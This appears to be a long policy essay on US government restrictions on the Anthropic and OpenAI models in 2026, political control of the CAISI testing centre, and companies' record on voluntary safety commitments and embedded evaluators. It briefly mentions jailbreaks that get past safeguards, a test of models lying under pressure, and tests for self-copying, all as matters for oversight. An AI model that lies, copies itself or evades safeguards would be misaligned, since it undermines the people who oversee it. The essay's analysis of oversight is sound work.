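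Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that some of the model's answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. This theory avoids the problem of access, since users do receive the answers. But it would justify blocking dangerous answers, and it would justify banning all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters did not work, which was the point in dispute. The Harvard essay adds that Lutnick's letter restricted the models but did not identify any controlled items that their answers would help build.

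The rule Lutnick cited was also much narrower than his order. It concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but he restricted foreign nationals from all countries, including allies. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such access.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* focuses more on how the department used its power. It calls the breadth of the order unprecedented and notes that the government published neither the order nor its reasons. It was also unclear why the department had singled out Anthropic. The article recommends public guidance on the threat, what a company must do to address it, and whether other models could face the same treatment.

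A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing in part that using a model is not an export. The Export Control Reform Act makes such suits harder than usual because it exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. Judges can still hear constitutional claims and claims that officials exceeded their authority under the statute. But the department lifted the controls a week after the suit began, so the government could argue that there was nothing left to decide.

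The government's legal theory was doubtful, but that did little to restrain it. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same evening, since defiance could have led to prosecution. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, observes that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the sale. An agency can win this kind of dispute without defending its theory in court.

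In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. According to S&P Global (2026), he denied that the decision rested on a phone call and pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. But Transformer found that CAISI had only a peripheral role and that the outcome depended on a contest for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Kessler also told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the June order's voluntary path.

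### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had a similar experience two weeks after Anthropic, but before its model reached the public. The White House's cyber and science offices asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer", and puts the initial number of partners at 20.

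CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. The company released the model on 9 July, two weeks after news of the request. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this in a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted". Yet Lutnick had reportedly wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve the model, and sources cited by Tom's Hardware said he had warned Altman not to release it without approval.

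This was a much better way to check a model than the treatment of Fable. Testers had time to work, nobody yet depended on the model, and the delay was well within the 30 days that the June order allows for voluntary early access. But no one outside the negotiations knows what OpenAI had to show. If the government had refused, the company would have had no decision to appeal, because officials denied making one. OpenAI accepted the delay but objected to the arrangement as a long-term default, arguing in a blog post quoted by Cybersecurity Dive that it kept the best tools from defenders as well as other users.

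Officials applied a rough standard to both OpenAI and Anthropic. One official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration, and a source gave GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" capability as the reason for the request to OpenAI. OpenAI also agreed to wait, while Anthropic refused to withdraw a model it had already released. These facts could explain most of the difference in treatment without any favouritism.

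However, the administration had been in conflict with Anthropic for months. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or to control autonomous weapons. In response, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation it had never before applied to an American business. When the export controls came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated them. This does not prove that Lutnick acted out of hostility, but without a published standard, outsiders could not tell whether the controls were a security decision or a punishment, and other companies had reason to fear losing a product over a political dispute.

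### Political control of CAISI

An office that publishes its findings can make arbitrary decisions easier to spot. In 2026 the administration weakened CAISI's ability to play that role.

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre. According to Transformer, the White House removed him four days into the job, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. The department says Burns was still completing the hiring process when it decided not to appoint him (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). It did not publicly object that he would oversee tests of a company he had just left and of its rivals. That would have been a reasonable objection, though recusal rules could have dealt with the conflict.

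His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that Fall was resigning after three months. Officials leave in every administration, but a centre that loses two leaders in a few months will find it hard to recruit experts or resist pressure from more senior officials.

In early June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models while agencies implemented Trump's new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross among those who gave the instruction. The officials were reportedly worried that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That is a good reason to withhold details of a weakness until the developer has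 fixed it, but it does not explain why CAISI could not publish a short summary afterwards, as UK AISI does with much of its work.

The halt was also selective, since NIST lists new CAISI evaluations of Chinese models after June but none of American ones. Khanna (2026), a letter to Lutnick from the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, cites reports that CAISI no longer publishes findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's AI Action Plan told it to study them. In June a Republican senator, Ted Budd, also asked officials to let CAISI publish again as far as possible, arguing that its research helps private testers and developers (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

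The White House also moved closer to CAISI's daily work. Reuters relayed a report that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, to help manage the centre as early as April. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Closer ties could make the government more competent, because test results are useless if they never reach the people who make decisions. The drawback is that officials who negotiate over releases would rather not have their own testers contradict them, and testers who report to those officials know it. Cairncross and Kratsios lead the two offices that asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. If CAISI had concluded on 12 June that Fable's safeguards were strong, nothing would have obliged the White House to listen or allowed CAISI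 to tell the public.

### Regulatory capture

Political interference and regulatory capture can both stop oversight from serving the public. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Axios reported in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026) that he had also called Amodei's November plan for legislation "regulatory capture".

Sacks's charge has a sound economic basis. Much of the cost of complying with a rule is the same for a large company as for a small one. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million but only 0.2% for one earning $10 billion. Anthropic can afford evaluators and long reports more easily than a rival that has just crossed the threshold. But Anthropic's June framework would exempt most start-ups, so the argument applies better to mid-sized competitors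 than to the small developers people usually have in mind.

A rule can be good even if a company stands to gain from it. Safety standards that keep careless competitors out may benefit an established airline, but they also benefit its passengers. The test is whether a rule reduces risk enough to justify its burden, and whether a less burdensome rule would do the same. Anthropic has also had little success with its proposals so far. They have met "a chilly reception" outside the company, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

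Sacks has sometimes seemed inconsistent about government restrictions. He defended the order against Fable, but after the White House asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, he warned that the country would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", as Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported. He may have seen Fable as an isolated case and the request to OpenAI as the start of a policy.

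Other critics fear regulatory capture but want more regulation. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) rejects both Trump's view that no regulation is needed and the idea of leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting him design the rules for an industry in which his company is ahead. Karpf thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and expects the company to revise them if they hinder it.

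Karpf's best argument is against embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but the law requires banks to admit supervisors. Karpf also points out that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so an evaluator who works beside its employees and has the same skills, but earns a fifth as much, will eventually apply to work there. Using money from the industry's investors to match those salaries would create a different conflict of interest. Karpf compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

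Two months later, Amodei proposed legally requiring embedded evaluators. This would answer the objection that a company could send them away, but not the objection about pay, which also applies to government testers.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande interviewed 17 policy experts about how AI companies influence American policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems officials think about. Thirteen named advocacy such as lobbying, ten named influence over academic research, and nine named control of information. The experts were mainly worried that regulatory capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Sacks, by contrast, fears strict rules that protect the leading companies. The interviews can identify how companies might influence policy,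 but they cannot measure how often that influence changes a decision.

None of these channels requires a binding law. A voluntary scheme may even be easier to capture, because companies help write it and can leave if they dislike it. Officials also don't have to explain whose suggestions they adopted. The administration showed large developers its early-access framework while the public could not read it, and Meta's chief executive drafted the accord that his company would sign.

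In its settlement with the government, Anthropic promised early access to future models, staff to work alongside government testers, and a large amount of computing power for government research. That help would be valuable to a centre as small as CAISI, but would also make it more dependent on a company it has to judge.

Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, the methods that get past a model's safeguards. An agreed scale would have been very useful in June, and companies know the subject best. One of the draft scale's four criteria is how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools, including other AI models, allow. Amazon's discovery would have scored low on that criterion.

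The criterion is sensible for judging a single model, but it can understate the danger from the industry as a whole. If five companies released equally dangerous models with equally weak safeguards, a jailbreak of any one of them would add little to what attackers could already do with the other four. Each would score low on the criterion, even though the five together had made the world much less safe. A public agency might notice this and add a fixed limit, which companies have less reason to do because the scale will judge their own products.

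Companies can also use an official's power against one another. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it probably did not intend to cause a shutdown. But its call started a process that gave Anthropic 90 minutes to respond. A less scrupulous company could exploit the same process by exaggerating a real flaw in a competitor's new model.

### Protections against arbitrary decisions

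On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about the Fable order. They asked what standard and evidence the department used, whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem, and who could restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Under a fair procedure, officials would answer most of these questions before using their power. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

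With **published criteria**, developers would know in advance what could lead to a suspension. The government could keep its hacking tests secret but publish the level of danger that could trigger a suspension, and whether it compares a model with others already in use. In June, that comparison would have decided the outcome. Applying the same criteria to every developer would also make favouritism easier to prove.

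Written reasons would have shown whether the order rested on Amazon's discovery, on foreign military intelligence or on Anthropic's list of partners. Each problem has a different remedy. Better filters would address what Amazon found, but a problem with the partners would require only changes to the list. A natural next step would be to require officials to choose the least restrictive remedy that works. Anthropic's eventual fix sends blocked requests to an older model, and officials could have asked for something similar while Fable stayed online.

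A government can give reasons for a decision and still keep some evidence secret. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court considered a presidential order that made a Chinese-owned company give up wind farms near a naval site. The court held that the company had a constitutional right to notice, to the unclassified evidence and to a chance to rebut it before losing its property, but that classified evidence could stay secret.

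**An appeal** makes those rights useful in practice if it is quick. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could demand a hearing on a suspension of up to 45 days. The Fable controls lasted only 18 days, so a hearing that took three weeks to arrange would have come too late. A better rule might require a first hearing within a few days, before a judge or panel cleared to read secret evidence. A rich developer could use appeals to keep a dangerous model on the market, but Congress could prevent that by leaving a suspension in force until the judge or panel ruled.

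**Time limits** matter because the case for an emergency order can weaken quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that suspending a model does 1 unit of harm a day, and that leaving it online would do 20 units a day if the alleged danger is real. Suspension is then worthwhile when the chance of real danger is above 5%. If officials put the chance at 10% on a Friday, they are right to suspend the model, and each day of suspension has an expected net benefit of 1 unit. If tests by Monday cut the chance to 2%, each further day does an expected net harm of 0.6 units. The first three days would have gained 3 units, but fifteen more would lose 9. An order that was reasonable when officials issued it can thus become a mistake if they leave it in place. If it expired after a few days unless they produced new evidence, they would have to reassess the danger.

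**An independent agency** could apply these rules with less pressure from the White House. Its director might serve a fixed term, and the law might require it to publish its findings even when the president disagreed. The AI Security and Innovation Act would take a smaller step by writing CAISI's role into law, which would help insulate the centre from politics, according to Transformer. The act would also order a study of moving CAISI out of NIST.

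Making an agency legally independent may not protect it from presidential control. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of several supposedly independent agencies while lawsuits over their dismissal continued. An agency that answered to nobody would also be a poor choice to make decisions about war, espionage and relations with China. Congress could instead have career testers establish what a model can do and publish as much as is safe, while an elected administration decides how to respond and gives its reasons publicly. The president could still overrule the experts, but the public would know.

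Testers can have some of this freedom without a separate agency, as they do in Britain. UK AISI is part of a government department, and ministers could silence it much as the White House silenced CAISI. But so far it has continued to publish findings about the most powerful American models. That depends on the restraint of current ministers. A legal duty to publish would be harder for their successors to abandon.

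## Do companies keep their voluntary safety commitments?

Companies can easily drop voluntary safety commitments, so the case for relying on them depends heavily on what companies have done so far. AI developers have made public safety promises since 2023, and outsiders have checked several times whether they kept them. Companies have generally kept the promises that were easy to keep and easy for outsiders to see. Their record is worse or unknown on promises that were harder to keep or harder to see, and Anthropic dropped its most demanding promise before the promise ever required it to act.

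### Eight promises to the White House

The Biden White House published the first major set of promises in a three-page document. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, followed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same issues came into force.

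*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on the eight commitments. The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where 11 scored zero.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
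| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and proper uses | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Attack their own models to find weaknesses, with outside help | 35% |
| Help to solve society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 17% |

All the figures in the table except the last come from a slightly earlier version of the paper, in which the overall average was 53%. That version gave two figures for model weights, 17% and 23%, because Palantir had a zero in one place and full marks in another.

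The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the promise. One of the three indicators on model weights shows how the scoring worked:

1. The companies had promised to limit access to the weights to "those whose job function requires it".
2. The researchers collected what each company had published about this by the end of 2024. They ignored leaks and press reports.
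3. Two of them separately gave the company a 1 if its documents showed that it did this, and a 0 if they did not. Each had to supply a source and a quotation.
4. If the two disagreed, the whole team discussed the case and settled on a score.

Anthropic got a 0 because it had publicly described its tools for managing access but had not specifically stated that they restricted access to weights. OpenAI and Microsoft each got a 1 because they had described controls on access to weights.

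The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. Roughly half of the final scores were 1s, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The scorers disagreed on the rest largely because the promises were vague. For example, companies had promised to "protect children" without saying what would count as doing so.

### What a zero means

Anthropic may well have restricted access to its weights in 2024 without publishing the fact. Because silence counted as failure, the score measures a combination of two things:

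score = share of promised actions taken × share of those actions that the company documented in public

A score of 17% on weight security could mean that companies took every precaution they promised and documented about one in six, or that they took a third of them and documented half of those. Readers cannot tell from public documents which is closer to the truth.

A score of zero therefore doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and that describing security measures in detail could help thieves. But for each of the three indicators on model weights, at least one company passed, so some disclosure was evidently possible. The researchers mainly recommend that future commitments require companies to publish evidence, such as a report six months after signing.

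The scoring was also generous in places. A company that made no audio or image models got full marks for labelling them, which is why that commitment has a high average. Without that commitment, the overall average falls to about 46%. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

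Even an accurate score would not show that the promises changed what companies did. Every company reported what its models could do, but a company that wants to sell a model would do that anyway. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, but more careful companies may have signed earlier, and the researchers suspect that the commitments fit the first group's ordinary business practices better. Measuring the effect would require comparing signatories with similar companies that never signed, and hardly any exist.

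Some companies did what a commitment literally required but did little to serve its purpose. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer published *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, for which the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman examined the rewards that companies offered for reporting flaws. Google, Microsoft and Meta offered rewards, but not for reporting ways past a model's safeguards, which are among the most important flaws to find. He also found that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a capability the White House text specifically mentioned. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, a possible precursor to self-copying.

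Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI had broken its promise on rewards because its rewards programme excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues, using evidence from up to five months later, gave OpenAI full marks on the same commitment. OpenAI may have changed its programme in between, or the assessors may have interpreted the loosely worded promise differently. Either way, a company criticised like this can usually interpret the promise in a way that means it has complied.

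Promises that include a number are harder to reinterpret. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024. Fortune reported later that month that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and had never given it anything close to the promised share.

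### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a more specific promise, that each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), each framework had to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached that point. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below that point.

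Sixteen companies signed at first, and the total later rose to 20. Twelve published something by the deadline or close to it:

- Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks by the time of the Seoul summit.
- Magic, an American start-up, and Naver, a South Korean internet company, published theirs in the summer of 2024.
- Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia published theirs shortly before or around the French summit.
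- xAI published only a draft in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months. It took six.

The other eight had not published a framework by November 2025, including all three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI. That means 60% of the signatories kept a promise that required little more than writing a document. The rate is higher among companies at the frontier, since all the leading American developers published. The burst of publications just before the deadline suggests that the date had some effect, which is encouraging for the promises with deadlines in the White House accord of September 2026.

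The frameworks differ greatly in how much they promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 weighted criteria to compare all twelve with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54%, so most companies could have improved a lot using existing practices.

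The frameworks were often weakest in the parts that would bind a company. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who would decide. Seven scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk.

xAI did set numbers, but they show that a precise threshold can still be lax. In its framework of August 2025, it used a test of whether a model lies under pressure as a measure of the danger of losing control. It would release a model that lied in fewer than half of the cases. Anyone can check whether xAI kept that promise, but keeping it would not be very reassuring.

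These scores also measure written commitments, not conduct, and Stelling and colleagues warn that a company's practice may be better or worse than its documents. A company with a vague framework can easily comply with it, so it could keep every promise and still score very low for what it promised. Ratings of wider safety practices give a similar ranking, though. In its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D.

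Anthropic activated biological safeguards in May 2025, and OpenAI did so in July, because of rules they had written for themselves. Both accepted some cost and some annoyance to customers, which is some evidence that companies follow their own rules when those rules apply.

In other cases, companies released models to the public before publishing information about their safety tests. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short safety document about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, which it denied. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its safety results in August.

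### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the template for many later frameworks. In it, Anthropic promised that if a model became too capable for the safeguards then available, it would stop training or deploying the model until better ones were ready. In February 2026 the company replaced the policy with a third version that omits this promise.

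Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- **Thresholds were harder to judge than expected.** Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.
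- **Governments had not acted.** The company had hoped that reaching a dangerous capability would persuade other developers and governments to adopt safeguards too. In Washington, the priority had shifted to competitiveness and growth.
- **No company could meet the strictest requirements alone.** Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

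Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It could have technically kept its promise by making its future safeguards easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research institute in Oxford, notes that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. The company also promised to match rivals' safeguards when they were more effective and cost about the same, and to publish a detailed report on its models' risks every three to six months.

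Competition was the main reason. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said in an interview quoted by PC Gamer that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, it loses influence and the ability to do safety research without making the public any safer.

That argument is reasonable, but it also applied in 2023. Anthropic already had rivals when it wrote the pause into its policy and could have added the condition then. People who trusted the company, joined it or opposed new laws because of the promise had no way to know that Anthropic would drop it if it became too hard to keep. Anthropic revised the policy when the safeguards that the old version would eventually have required looked unattainable, which is when a promise to pause would have mattered.

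In November 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This is a promise of a kind, but it has no threshold, and only Anthropic can judge whether the condition has been met.

Other companies had made their commitments conditional earlier. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. It also removed persuasion from the risks the framework covers and said it would handle that risk through its usage rules. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its use of the measures in its framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It reasoned that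 one company's precautions do little good if a rival takes none.

Under its framework of February 2025, Meta would stop developing a model if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and Meta could not reduce the risk. A model would not meet the first condition if another company had already released one that could do the same.

Each of these clauses is defensible for one company, but together they could allow standards across the industry to fall. Once one developer lowers its safeguards, the others are allowed to follow, and each can truthfully say that it kept its commitments. Stelling and colleagues raise this concern, and add that companies rarely explain changes well enough for outsiders to distinguish a sensible update from a retreat. By July 2026 Anthropic had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which has a changelog and a separate appendix on commitments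 related to competitors, so readers can at least follow what changed.

Revisions also make broken promises harder to count, because a company cannot break a commitment it has already withdrawn. In the two-company game described earlier, withdrawing was the way to avoid the penalty for cheating. The largest retreat so far, by Anthropic, happened in roughly this way, though the company did face some criticism, partly because it announced the change openly.

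The old policy still did some good. According to Anthropic, having to comply with it pushed staff to build better filters for dangerous biological requests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and legislators in California, New York and the EU later turned parts of the idea into law. The policy therefore helped to produce legal requirements that Anthropic must still meet, even though it has abandoned its original promise.

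### Evaluators inside the companies

Public documents cannot show whether a company protects its model weights, and a company that judges its own thresholds can judge them leniently. Evaluators embedded in the company might help with both problems. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the finished model is not enough, and that outsiders also need to see whether a company's monitoring covers all its internal uses of a model and how staff respond to warnings.

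Anthropic's scheme began on 15 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, equipment and a workspace in its offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that evaluators can see information that would help criminals or competitors, then give the public their reasoned conclusions.

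OpenAI followed on 16 November with pilots involving Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but the company delivered narrower access. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The table compares the arrangements with the most public detail.

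| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Agreed models, data and staff | A few models, selected tests and records |
| Publication | Results of its risk assessments | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
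| What the company can redact | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

All three groups are allowed to disclose that redactions affected their conclusions. This right is valuable because readers will trust a reassuring report less if they know something important is missing.

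METR published its first results from inside Anthropic on 5 November, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. No outsider could have made that judgement from public information, and Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing it.

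METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. This is a good reason, since helping rivals accelerate would make the risk worse, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR on the most important points. METR reduced this problem by publishing a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

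**Talking to staff.** OpenAI's most restrictive terms are those on interviews. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wanted to report a problem quietly would have good reason not to approach Apollo.

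Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo adds that it can disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours, but it gives the company a say over the findings that are hardest to obtain any other way.

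Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. Transluce plans a broader assessment in early 2027, which should show whether OpenAI follows through.

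The four groups also have different purposes. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it does little to check whether OpenAI keeps its promises.

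Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, apart from computing power, equipment and a workspace. Anthropic, by contrast, pays its evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluating AI (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). That averages at least $200 million a year each, more than 13 times CAISI's funding in 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

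No law requires a developer to host embedded evaluators, so either company can let an agreement lapse. OpenAI's pilots expire within months. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings.

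The newsletter writer SE Gyges objects to the Anthropic scheme on similar grounds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). Gyges argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company socially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to stand aside if it were held to the rules for financial auditors.

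METR's review, published seven weeks later, is some evidence against the charge that METR would not criticise Anthropic. But the criticism was mild, since METR disagreed about an early warning while accepting that the overall risk is low. Nobody yet knows what would happen if METR concluded that Anthropic should withdraw its best-selling model. Anthropic would find it hard to end the arrangement quietly, because people would notice if six evaluators left after a dispute. OpenAI could more easily decline to renew a six-week pilot.

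### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Other industries have relied on self-regulation for much longer. In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry feared strict new laws, and in 1988 its trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched a self-regulation program called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt principles and codes on matters such as pollution, transport and plant safety. They reported their own progress, and the association did not at first require outside inspections.

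Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). American law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals each year, so they could follow members and non-members from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each factory's emissions with those expected for its size and industry. They then examined whether members improved faster once the programme had begun.

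Members reduced their relative pollution more slowly than non-members, and companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. King and Lenox concluded that some companies had joined to benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. The association had not expelled any company for this. The study was not an experiment, and members may have had harder problems to fix, but it does not support the idea that the codes sped up improvement.

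Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a similar conclusion with later data in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013). They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in a separate study, they found that membership made industrial accidents much less likely. A plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while most of the harm from pollution falls on people living nearby.

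If so, AI companies are more likely to keep promises that protect themselves. A developer would lose its most valuable asset if its model weights were stolen, so it probably guards them better than its 2024 disclosures suggested. It has a weaker incentive to prevent a stranger from using its model to make a pathogen, or to slow down for the sake of people who are not its customers.

### The nuclear operators' institute

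American nuclear power companies did better. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a reactor joined. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how it worked. The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could destroy the industry.

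INPO sent a team, including experienced staff from other companies, to each plant every year or two. The team watched operators at work for about two weeks, and INPO then graded the plant. It kept the grades from the public but revealed them to the chief executives as a group, so the head of a badly run plant had to face colleagues whose businesses that plant put at risk. The industry's insurer also saw the grades and charged poor performers more. Emergency shutdowns and other signs of trouble became much rarer during the 1980s, but the government also tightened its rules in those years, so the improvement was not all due to INPO.

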